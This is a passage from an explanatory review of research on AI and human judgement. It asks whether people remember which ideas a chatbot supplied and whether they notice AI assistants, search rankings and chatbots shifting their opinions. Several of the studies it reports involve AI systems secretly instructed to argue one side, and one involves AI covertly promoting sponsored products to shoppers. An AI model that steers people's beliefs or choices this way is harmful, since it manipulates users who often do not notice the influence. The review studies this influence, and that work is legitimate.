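So the low score for the chatbot's ideas may be due less to weaker memory than to people's reasonable but mistaken inference that they must have thought of an idea because they wrote the text. Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which treats ideas and sentences separately, misses some of the dependence between answers. Perfect and Stark's results suggest that this inference isn't the full explanation, though. Their participants still claimed the ideas they had improved as their own, even though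 they saw no text that could remind them of having worked on an idea.

Participants may also have recognised their own writing style instead of remembering the occasion. More than half said that tone, grammar or length had sometimes helped them decide. Zindulka and colleagues think memory contributed more, because people in other studies could identify AI-generated text only about 50 to 55% of the time. But those people were mostly judging strangers' writing, and it is easier to tell one's own sentences from a chatbot's, especially for someone who knows they never use words like "underscores". The study could have measured how much style reveals by asking outsiders to sort the same sentences after reading other samples of the participant's writing.

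### Confidence about the source

People were almost as confident in the mixed cases, even though these were much harder. When participants had written the sentence themselves, their accuracy about the source of the idea was 92.4% if the idea was theirs and 37.7% if it was the chatbot's, but their average confidence fell only from 85 to 80 out of 100. The scale ran from "very unsure" to "very sure", so a rating of 80 means that they felt fairly sure, not that they expected to be right 80% of the time.

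When the participant had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence, or the reverse, confidence did not help to identify correct answers about the idea's source. People were at most two points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. When the participant or the chatbot had done both, confidence was a modest guide to whether these answers were correct. For answers about who had written the sentence, it was a modest guide in all four combinations.

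At the end, participants estimated what percentage of their answers had been correct. On average, they overestimated their scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These are relative differences, so someone who got 50% right and overestimated by 12% would have guessed 56%. People who estimated higher scores for ideas were not reliably more accurate.

This evidence of overconfidence is weaker than the evidence from the individual ratings, because some participants may have estimated a different score from the one the researchers calculated. The researchers asked participants only how many sources they had identified correctly, but the scores also gave credit for rejecting sentences participants had never seen.

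### How far the results extend

The experiment used one chatbot, running GPT-4.1 mini, and a set task with short ideas and sentences. The problems were designed to avoid strong emotions and opinions, so participants may have cared less about their answers than Ines does about her nephew's health. She might remember a point better if it mattered to her, or if she had spent an afternoon arguing about it.

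The constant switching probably made the sources harder to remember than they would be for someone with regular habits. Someone who never uses AI for first drafts knows a first draft was their own without having to remember writing it. The software also prevented participants from rewriting the chatbot's text, which people often do outside the laboratory and which might lead to even more mistakes. Finally, an idea produced "with AI support" could still have been the participant's own. They could have typed it into the chatbot and copied the reply, and the researchers would have counted it as the chatbot's idea.

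The study also asked about sources only when people remembered working on the sentence. They recognized an estimated 87.9% of sentences when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording, compared with 97.6% when they had worked unaided. If forgotten sentences counted as errors, accuracy about who supplied the idea would fall from 79.3% to about 70% for the chatbot's work, but only from 92.4% to about 90% for the participant's own. People who rely on the chatbot for both the idea and the wording may therefore avoid confusion about the source partly because they forget some of the work.

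As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication. In a related study, *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), 101 German speakers read trivia on what looked like six websites, three of them with AI-written content. In a surprise test, they recognised the statements well but barely remembered whether each came from an AI or a human site. They also barely remembered which particular site each came from, so they may not have paid attention to sources at all.

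Readers may be unable to say where a text came from even when it carries an explicit label. In the online experiment in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of readers whose text had a label naming an AI source later said that it had given no source. Most of those who noticed a source correctly named AI. The framework explains how people misjudge an origin based on what they remember, but these readers may never have formed a memory of the label.

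### Longer documents and code

Studies of longer work have mostly measured whether people feel that the result is theirs, which is different from remembering who wrote what. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) analysed results from 55 computer science students who wrote three short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code but scored 41% on a test of what they had just done, compared with 53% for the search group, and the gap was about the same two days later. The ChatGPT group considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the search group. No one can tell whether the 45% figure was accurate without comparing each student's estimate with a record of the session.

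In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) had logs of students' conversations with a chatbot and the revision histories of their essays. Five of the eight students who could send the chatbot only three messages said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight who had unlimited access. The researchers didn't use the logs to test whether students could identify the source of particular passages. Students' answers about submitting the essay may also depend on what their university allows, so a student might remember exactly what the chatbot contributed and still be unsure whether to submit it.

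People's sense of owning a work can also differ from their willingness to claim authorship of it or take responsibility for it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 people felt less ownership of code as the AI contributed more, but were about as willing to be held accountable for it. In earlier research by Draxler and colleagues, people felt little ownership of generated text but still publicly declared themselves its authors. A public claim of authorship may therefore reflect what people think authors are entitled to claim more than what they remember.

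Programmers report practical difficulty telling AI-generated code from their own. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), one wanted a tool to show which sections were AI-generated, and another found it annoying when new AI-generated code mixed with their own unsaved changes. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, whose author revises manuscripts about 20 times, suggests that after enough rounds of alternating edits with an AI, writers may no longer be able to tell which wording was originally theirs. The article acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence on this, and Zindulka and colleagues' study doesn't test it because participants wrote each sentence only once.

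## Whether people notice that an AI system has moved their judgement

Someone might remember exactly which sentences an AI assistant wrote and still not know whether it changed their opinion. To test whether people notice such changes, researchers measure how far a system shifted people's judgements, using a control group or opinions recorded in advance, and then ask the same people about the system. In most of these experiments, the system shifted people's judgements, but only a minority said it had. However, researchers have often asked whether the system seemed biased, which is a different question from whether it changed anyone's mind.

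### Writing with a one-sided assistant

In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people replied to an online post about social media, either alone or with an assistant that had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Raters who read a sample of its full-sentence suggestions judged that 86% supported the intended side.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the opposite direction. The assistants influenced the writing of people who rushed most, but even those who spent four to six minutes on a reply of about five sentences leaned towards the assistant's side.

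These participants also rated two statements about the assistant, that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and that it had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

| | People who shared the assistant's view | People who held the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had affected their thinking or argument | 34% | about 20% |

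People who shared the assistant's view also accepted more of its suggestions, so they may have been right to report more influence on their argument. But the two columns don't separate people cleanly by their original views. Jakesch and colleagues asked only at the end what people had believed at the start, so that nobody would feel committed to an opinion before writing. The assistant had shifted these answers too, so some people in the first column may have changed their minds and misremembered their earlier view, like the students who recalled having always opposed busing.

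Several of the same researchers worked on the follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The team preregistered both, recording its plans before collecting the data.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had an AI assistant that favoured testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the purpose harder to guess.

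The people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who had written alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. So even someone who could recall every argument they had read, and judge how persuasive each one was, might miss part of the assistant's influence.

Williams-Ceci suggests that people may have adjusted their opinion to fit what they had written, inferred their opinion from it, or found that the assistant's side of the question came to mind more easily. The researchers didn't design the experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

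About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* both say that these people's opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", but that could also describe the average for everyone with an assistant. If the opinions of people who rejected everything did shift, P7's defence that he or she had chosen not to use some suggestions is even weaker than it looked. However, these people were not a random sample, and they may have disagreed with the assistant more from the start. If so, comparing them with the control group would understate the assistant's effect on them.

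In the second experiment, the researchers accounted for starting opinions by recording the views of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about one of four assigned topics. According to the press release *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the assistant took the liberal side on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and the conservative side on fracking and voting rights for felons. The opinions of people who used it shifted towards its side, while those of the control group did not. Both experiments measured opinions only in the short term, so they don't show whether the shift lasts.

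Roughly three quarters of the people who had an AI assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

### What these answers can prove

Someone can call the suggestions balanced and still think they influenced her, just as a reader can find an article fair and say that it changed her mind. The wording also combined two questions, so a person who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided could not answer accurately.

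People may be poor judges of balance when a system agrees with them. A commentary in The Transmitter describes experiments in which participants often called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair", even when the chatbots only repeated what the participants already thought. This fits the 2023 results, where people who shared the assistant's view were the least likely to notice its slant.

The second statement is more directly about influence, but it doesn't separate a changed opinion from a new argument for an old opinion, which is what P4 reported. People can also choose the middle answer on a five-point scale, which isn't a denial of influence.

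Even if everyone took the statement to be about their opinion, applying the method for finding the minimum number of false denials to the 2023 figures doesn't prove that any denial was false. The ten-point difference in the survey means that at least 10% of the people with the favourable assistant called social media good and wouldn't have done so without it. But between 20% and 34% said that the assistant had affected them, and everyone it won over could be among those people.

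An average shift also implies a minimum number of people who moved. On a scale from 1 to 5, nobody can move by more than 4 points. If the average shift in the first 2026 experiment was 0.45 points, the share of people who moved towards the assistant's side was at least

0.45 ÷ 4 = 0.11, or about 11%.

This minimum would be the true share only if each of those people had moved from one end of the scale to the other, which is hard to believe after a short essay. If nobody moved by more than one point, at least 45% moved. If a fifth of users also admitted influence, as in the 2023 group that disagreed with its assistant, at least 25% of users would have moved without admitting it. That seems closer to the truth, but it depends on a guess about how far one essay can move a person.

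The second experiment allows a better test because it recorded people's earlier opinions. The control group's opinions didn't change on average over the same weeks, so if the people who denied being influenced had moved towards the assistant's side as a group, at least some of their denials would almost certainly be false. This wouldn't show which denials were false, because a person's rating can change from 3 to 4 in a few weeks for reasons unrelated to any assistant.

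A group average can also hide influence that moves people in opposite directions, as Smith and Miller objected in the case of the job applicant. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants stated a belief, saw an AI system's response and stated the belief again. In 21.0% of cases they abandoned their original side for the AI's, but in 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position. Some of those changes may have been misunderstandings, because participants often mistook which side the AI had taken. A participant who made this mistake might sincerely report having followed the AI's advice after moving away from it.

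### People who know that the material is biased

People who notice that a system is biased might suspect that it has affected them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether knowing about the bias also protects people from its influence. In their second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others straight afterwards. Neither group's views shifted less than those of participants who received no warning.

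This result is useful because the researchers chose at random who would learn about the bias. It shows that people can know about the bias and still be swayed by it, so a person who correctly says "I could see it was slanted" has given little evidence that they resisted it.

Other warnings have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a general warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate people. A more specific version added that this AI had been instructed to make the participant agree or disagree with the statement under discussion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

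In the disclosure study, participants gave an average rating of 4.87 out of 7 to the statement that their conversation partner was trying to influence their opinion. Some of that awareness may have come from the disclosures. Their average support for the policy position they discussed still rose from 50 to 61 on a 100-point scale. Many participants evidently recognised an attempt to persuade them, but they could have believed that it had failed.

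Shoppers seem to notice less. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose products using either ordinary search placement or conversational AI, which in some cases covertly promoted sponsored items. The AI steered many of the choices, and few people detected it. Participants did not readily give up the products they had been steered towards when the researchers offered them cash instead. Someone who values a product in this way can honestly name its good qualities as a reason for buying it. The detection question, like the one about balance, was about what the AI was doing, so the answers don't show what the shopper would have bought without it.

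### Biased search results and answer boxes

Robert Epstein and his colleagues at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California have studied the same problem with search engines. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports three experiments from 2016 with 1,137 people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. The topics were whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be.

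Participants read a short summary of each side, gave their opinion, and then spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation of Google with 30 real web pages. For about two thirds of participants, the pages ran from most favourable to one side to most favourable to the other. The control group saw pages that alternated between the two sides.

The number of people who chose the side at the top of their rankings rose, in relative terms, by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation. On artificial intelligence, the number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, a net gain of 13 in every hundred. The net gains were 15 in every hundred for fracking and 10 for sexual orientation.

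To measure awareness, the researchers asked participants whether anything about the experiment had bothered them and, if so, what. They did not ask about bias directly because leading questions inflate the number of people who say yes. By this measure, 38.2% of the participants who saw biased rankings noticed the bias in the first experiment, 50.3% in the second and 28.6% in the third.

The open question avoids one error but can miss people who noticed the order and thought it normal for a search engine, since they would have no reason to mention it. Participants also didn't have to say whether the search had changed their opinion. Someone could complain that the results were slanted but believe they hadn't swayed her, or miss the slant and freely admit that the search had convinced her.

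Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, used a similar question in experiments on two candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom the American participants barely knew. The researchers searched the participants' written complaints for words such as "bias", "skewed" or "slanted". The experiments also tested answer boxes, which display a single answer above the search results. In the first experiment, the box and the results favoured the same candidate. In the second, the box favoured one candidate but the results were neutral.

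| What people saw | Share who reported bias | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate among them | Increase among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased results | 19.7% | 68.8% | 39.5% |
| Biased results and biased box | 27.2% | 76.9% | 40.7% |
| Neutral results and biased box | 19.3% | 12.5% | 44.4% |

The article also gives 12.5% as the share who reported bias in the last condition, which doesn't match its count of 23 people out of 119.

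Among people shown biased search results, those who reported the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Epstein and Li cite an earlier experiment in which the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias also shifted further on average. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people trust a computer's output even when they can see it favours someone.

But the researchers didn't control who noticed the bias. A participant who read more of the top-ranked pages would have had more chances both to see that they favoured one candidate and to be convinced by them. In that case, the extra reading would explain both the noticing and the larger shift, and noticing wouldn't itself have increased the shift. The answer box above neutral results produced the opposite pattern, though only 23 people reported bias there. The autocomplete experiment gives better evidence on whether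 awareness protects people, because it assigned warnings at random.

A third experiment imitated a voice assistant. Participants chose questions about two other Australian candidates from a list and heard answers that favoured one of them. One answer raised the number of votes for that candidate by 43.8%, and four answers raised it by 59.5%. When the second of the four answers favoured the opponent instead, the increase was still 59.2%, so hearing some praise for the opponent did not mean the assistant was fair. Epstein and colleagues report that disguising the bias in this way reduced awareness of it to almost zero.

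### Comparing reported influence across algorithms

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people about the influence of algorithms on their judgements and compared the answers with measurements of that influence. They showed 120 people clouds of 100 moving dots, each for one second. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots moved from left to right, 30 times alone and then 30 times with each of three algorithms.

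One algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The second overestimated it by 25 points on average. The third was too high on some trials and too low on others, with an average error about as large as the second's. Participants knew them only as algorithms A, B and C, and the order varied from person to person.

On each trial, participants gave their own estimate first. They then decided how much weight a joint answer should give to themselves and how much to the algorithm, before they could see what the algorithm had said. If a participant answered 53%, gave that answer a weight of 0.4, and the algorithm turned out to have answered 73%, the joint answer was

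(0.4 × 53) + (0.6 × 73) = 65%.

Participants saw the algorithm's answer only after giving their own estimate, so they couldn't copy it. If their estimates changed over the 30 trials, they must have learned something from earlier trials.

Participants overestimated by 2.7 points on average with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate algorithm, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

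At the end, the researchers asked participants, "To what extent were your responses influenced by the responses of algorithm A?", and asked the same about B and C. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the accurate algorithm's influence about 1.1 points higher than the biased one's and 1.3 points higher than the erratic one's. Yet by Glickman and Sharot's measurements, the biased algorithm had increased participants' bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

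Checking whether the algorithms that had equal effects received equal ratings is a stronger test than relying on a bare denial. If Ines says that her assistant didn't influence her, she may have a demanding idea of what counts as influence, or she may give low ratings to everything. Either habit would apply to all three algorithms, so neither would explain why someone rates one higher than another. The researchers can also make this comparison without deciding what a 3 or a 5 on the scale should mean.

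The claim that the effects were equal is the weakest part of the argument, since it requires comparing a rise in bias with a fall in error. Glickman and Sharot made this comparison in two ways. In one, they measured how far each algorithm's effect on a participant differed from the effects of the other two, in units of that participant's own variation across the three. By this measure, the biased algorithm's effect on bias was as distinct as the accurate algorithm's effect on accuracy.

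This measure discards the size of the effects. If the three algorithms raised one participant's bias by 4, 1 and 1 points, and another's by 40, 10 and 10, the first algorithm would get the same score for both, because its effect stands out equally relative to the variation in each participant's results. So the result shows that each algorithm had the most distinctive effect of its kind, but not that the two effects were equally large.

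The other method was to divide each change by its starting value. Average error fell by about a tenth from 15 points, while average bias more than quadrupled from 0.6 points. Dividing by a number so close to zero gives unstable results. When Glickman and Sharot made this comparison for each participant, they found no significant difference, but the margin of uncertainty was wide enough to include large differences in either direction, so the result is not strong evidence that the changes were equal.

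Participants may also have understood the question differently. It asked about "your responses", and they had given two on every trial: their own first estimate and the weights for the joint answer. Someone who gave the accurate algorithm most of the weight could correctly say it had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot measured influence only on the first estimates.

Comparing the biased algorithm with the erratic one avoids some of these problems. Participants rated the two as similarly influential, although only the biased algorithm reliably changed their bias. They may have rated influence by how good each algorithm's answers seemed, since the two were wrong by about the same amount.

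The biased algorithm's effect was also gradual. When another 50 people used only that algorithm for five blocks of trials, their bias grew by about one point per block. In a different task, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, and then saw the classification of an AI system that classified too many groups as more sad. At first, they judged about half of the groups to be more sad. By the last block with the AI, they judged 61% to be more sad before seeing its classification of each group, though no single trial would have felt like the one that changed their judgement.

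### Whether people are protecting their self-image

Participants might know that a biased system influenced them and prefer not to say so. Comparing their ratings of the two algorithms only partly rules this out, because a person who says she learned from the accurate algorithm and ignored the biased one sounds sensible. A wish to look good could therefore produce the same ratings as a failure to notice. That wish might also explain the denials in the writing experiments, although 34% of participants in the 2023 experiment who agreed with their assistant said that it had affected them.

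Self-image matters less when people judge changes in someone or something else. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed their opinions with chatbots whose stated opinions moved closer to theirs during the conversation. Participants sensed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated how much. They had little reason to be embarrassed about a change in the chatbot's position, and they had just read everything it said. At least some underestimates of how far an opinion has moved are therefore probably sincere.

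## Why people deny being influenced and fail to correct for it

Someone can suspect that an assistant has swayed her, want to undo the effect, and still end up with a distorted opinion. Timothy Wilson, who wrote the review with Nisbett, and Nancy Brekke explained why in 1994 and called the problem mental contamination. According to *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996), people can avoid a contaminated judgement only if they know that the influence occurred, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and can control their response well enough to adjust it.

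### What it takes to undo an influence

Suppose Ines would have put her support for the charge at 50 out of 100 without the assistant, and now puts it at 62, so the assistant has added 12 points. What happens next depends on which of the conditions she meets.

| Ines's situation | What she does | Her support | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't notice the influence | Nothing | 62 | +12 |
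| She notices but doesn't mind | Nothing | 62 | +12 |
| She thinks the suggestions put her off the charge | Adds 5 | 67 | +17 |
| She knows the direction but underestimates the size | Subtracts 4 | 58 | +8 |
| She knows the direction but overestimates the size | Subtracts 20 | 42 | −8 |
| She knows both but can't shake the feeling | Tries to subtract 12 and fails | 62 | +12 |
| She meets every condition | Subtracts 12 | 50 | 0 |

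The size of the influence is the hardest thing to know, because nobody can observe what Ines would have thought without the assistant. She has to guess, and she may guess badly even if she is honest and alert.

Correction can also do harm. If the assistant hadn't affected her, and a warning led her to subtract 8 points, she would have distorted a sound opinion. If half of a group ended up at 58 and the other half at 42, a researcher looking only at the average of 50 would conclude that the warning had worked, although everyone was still 8 points off.

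Wilson and Brekke reviewed earlier warning experiments and found seemingly contradictory results (quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, 2010). In some experiments awareness eliminated the contamination, and in others people adjusted too little. The table shows how both could happen, since the outcome depends on how closely people's guesses about the size of the effect happen to match its real size.

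### Warnings about an irrelevant number

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered in another context. It suits this question well because an arbitrary number doesn't support any particular answer, so people have nothing to gain from letting it influence them.

In one experiment, Wilson and colleagues gave most of the 549 students a note with an ID number on it. They said the number was random, but it was always between 1928 and 1935. Some students only checked the colour of the ink, while others had to compare the ID number with the number of doctors in the local phone book. The students then estimated how many doctors the book listed. The more attention they had to pay to the ID number, the higher their estimates were.

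When students were asked how writing down the number had affected their estimate, 79% chose the middle of a nine-point scale, which was labeled as meaning no effect. Yet these students estimated 322 doctors on average, compared with 221 among students who had received no number. This comparison probably understates the effect on them, because students with higher estimates tended to report more influence, and leaving those students out lowers the remaining group's average.

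In another experiment, students copied out numbers around 4,500, supposedly as handwriting samples, and then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Of those who copied numbers, 86% said the numbers had no effect on their estimates. Among these students, those who copied five pages gave an average estimate of 3,110, and those who copied one page gave an average of 1,402.

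Offering a prize for the most accurate answer should have made people want to avoid being influenced by a number they had seen, but it didn't detectably reduce the effect. Students whose prize depended on the question about doctors rated themselves as less influenced than other people, while those whose prize depended on a different question rated themselves as more influenced. Trying harder may therefore make people feel less influenced without reducing the influence, although only 22 students in this experiment both saw a number and rated its effect.

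The last experiment, with 408 students who knew little about the number of local doctors, added warnings. One group saw no ID number, and another saw one but got no warning. Seven more groups saw the number, were warned that a number in one's head can affect later answers, and were asked not to let this happen. Some warnings correctly said that large numbers raise people's estimates, one wrongly said that they lower them, and one gave no direction. The timing also varied, and one group heard about the effect only after giving an estimate, which they could then change.

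| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No number | 219 |
| Number seen, first estimate before a late warning | 745 |
| Correct warning in general terms | 487 |
| Correct warning that mentioned the ID number | 539 |
| The same warning, just after copying the number | 501 |
| Wrong warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |

Every group that saw the number gave higher estimates on average than the control group, which didn't see it. The unwarned group's average of 745 was 526 above the control group's, while the averages of the three correctly warned groups were 268 to 320 above it, so 51% to 61% of the effect remained after a correct warning. These percentages are rough because a few very high estimates can change an average a lot. Wilson and colleagues also found no reliable differences when they compared the groups that saw the number pair by pair.

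But people did respond to the content of the warnings. Students with the wrong warning gave reliably higher estimates than those with the three correct ones, and students who learned of the effect late lowered their first estimates. Some may only have been doing what the researchers seemed to want, but Wilson and colleagues consider this unlikely because the answers were anonymous. The warnings didn't include the size of the effect. Apparently people adjusted in the direction their warning indicated, and those with correct warnings stopped too soon, as Ines does when she subtracts 4 instead of 12.

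None of the warnings changed how much students said anchoring had influenced them. Their average rating was 5.23, close to the 5 that meant no effect. But the warnings did change how much influence they reported on other people, with average ratings ranging from 4.92 after the wrong warning to 6.06 after the latest one.

### The bias blind spot

Psychologists call this pattern the bias blind spot, after *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002). In the paper's first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. A second group of students rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85, a smaller gap.

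The second group rated themselves as no less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking, or underestimating how long a task will take. Vanity alone would have led them to play down these faults too. People notice these failings when they happen or when the deadline passes, and Pronin and colleagues concluded that the blind spot depends partly on whether a bias leaves evidence that the person can see. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport had similar results, but the biases that were hard to notice were mostly also the embarrassing ones, so the survey couldn't fully separate the effect of vanity from that of missing evidence.

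People may deny a bias immediately after showing it. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they would be rated less favourably on an objective measure. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

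Many of those 60 may have been right, since some students are more dependable than most. But if the 91 were typical of Stanford, and "average" meant the student in the middle, only about 45 of them could have been above it, so at least 15 of the 60 were wrong to stand by their ratings. As with the writing assistants, we can't tell from this arithmetic which ones were wrong.

In a third experiment, participants gave something closer to a source report. Pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers randomly told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student told they had done well considered the test more valid than their partner did. The researchers then showed both students all the scores and ratings, and asked how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the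 test. In those 15 pairs, students rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 out of 7 and the influence on themselves at 3.57. Nearly all of this gap came from students told they had done well judging partners told they had done badly. The students told they had done badly saw almost as much influence on themselves (3.40) as on their partners (3.60).

### Looking inward for bias

In the 2007 review *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin attributes the blind spot partly to the evidence people consult. They look inward for signs of bias and give great weight to what they find, although bias usually operates outside awareness. Ines would look for a moment when the assistant had pushed her and would instead find thoughts about air and children. She would find the same thoughts if the assistant had influenced her by bringing them to mind. She can't look inside other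 people's heads, so she judges their bias by how they behave or by what people generally do.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this explanation in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). Mandel, Collins and colleagues describe the main procedure in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). Participants read about several biases and rated either their own susceptibility or other people's. They also rated how much they had tried to find the relevant thoughts and motives in their own or other people's minds, and how much they had considered whether the description fitted people in general. Those judging themselves relied more on introspection, and those judging others relied more on how people generally behave. According to the 2007 paper's abstract, people also believe they should give introspection this weight when judging themselves.

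This is reasonable evidence for the explanation, but it relies on participants' reports of how they made a judgement, which Nisbett and Wilson taught psychologists to distrust. Someone who believes that people know themselves by looking inward might say she looked inward even if she didn't. Mandel and colleagues also knew of no replication of the result when they wrote.

Mandel and colleagues confirmed the bias blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 people, for every bias they tested, but they favour an explanation based on the questionnaire's wording. In the usual questionnaire, participants read that people show a certain bias and then rate how biased the average person is. A cooperative participant will accept the researcher's statement and rate the average person as biased. The statement doesn't imply anything about the participant in particular, so self-ratings can vary more, and the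 researchers found that they did. In the first experiment, 74% of people rated others above the middle of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves above it.

The second finding is weak support, because any explanation of the blind spot predicts higher ratings for others. The anchoring experiments also suggest that wording isn't the whole explanation. The students who copied numbers had read nothing about anchoring before they rated its effects, but they still thought the numbers had influenced others more than themselves (5.74 versus 5.15 on the nine-point scale). In the ID number experiment, the gap was only 0.2 points. The questionnaires may therefore exaggerate a blind spot that exists without them.

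People with a large blind spot are sometimes right that they are less biased than average. But Mandel and colleagues report that in an earlier study by West and colleagues, the size of people's blind spots was generally unrelated to how biased they were. People who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability or open-minded thinking had slightly larger blind spots, both in that study and in Mandel and colleagues' two experiments.

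Professional experience doesn't seem to help much either. According to Mandel and colleagues, forensic experts see bias as a problem in other experts' work but find much less of it in their own. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, recounts an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The prices influenced the valuations of estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and the neighbourhood. The agents could have defended using the asking price, since owners often base it on an appraisal, as Wilson and colleagues point out, but experience had given them a more professional-sounding explanation to offer.

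### Telling people that ChatGPT opposes their party

A warning about an AI system can reduce its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans, run between December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without deceiving anyone.

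Before the conversation, a random quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools instead of final authorities. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also read accurate information about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a real photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi and Democrats with Donald Trump.

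The outcome was how far people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, with Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

People who saw either partisan warning were also less persuaded than those who saw the general warning. Among people who strongly agreed with the belief at the start, 34.4% of the unwarned group completely abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of the group that saw the photograph. The warnings' effects did not reliably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

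These figures may understate how much of ChatGPT's influence the warnings removed. The researchers chose people because they agreed with a mistaken belief, and some would have agreed less when asked again, even without a conversation. If this accounted for 0.2 points of the 1.20-point fall, ChatGPT would have caused only 1.00 point, and the stronger warning would have removed 34% of its influence (0.34 ÷ 1.00). Every group had a conversation, so the experiment can't show how large this adjustment should be.

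The warned participants also found ChatGPT less persuasive, and it had in fact persuaded them less than it persuaded the others. But most of its influence remained even after the strongest warning, so a participant who said afterwards that she had seen through the bias and discounted it would often have been only partly right.

If the economists are right, the warnings left people with less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have had. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, participants who resisted ChatGPT may have corrected for an influence they would have wanted to keep.

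### Why this warning may have worked when others failed

Warnings made no difference in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, where an assistant completed people's sentences. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

One explanation is that the partisan warning gave people a motive to resist by telling them the system was biased against their own side, whereas the general warning named no opponent and left them more open to persuasion. An experiment that Requarth describes fits this explanation, because it used praise, which few people have a motive to resist. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them, and repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. These players still felt better and rated their own performance higher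 than players who received neutral feedback. Against this explanation, DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the warnings worked better on the strongest partisans or on those who most distrusted the other party.

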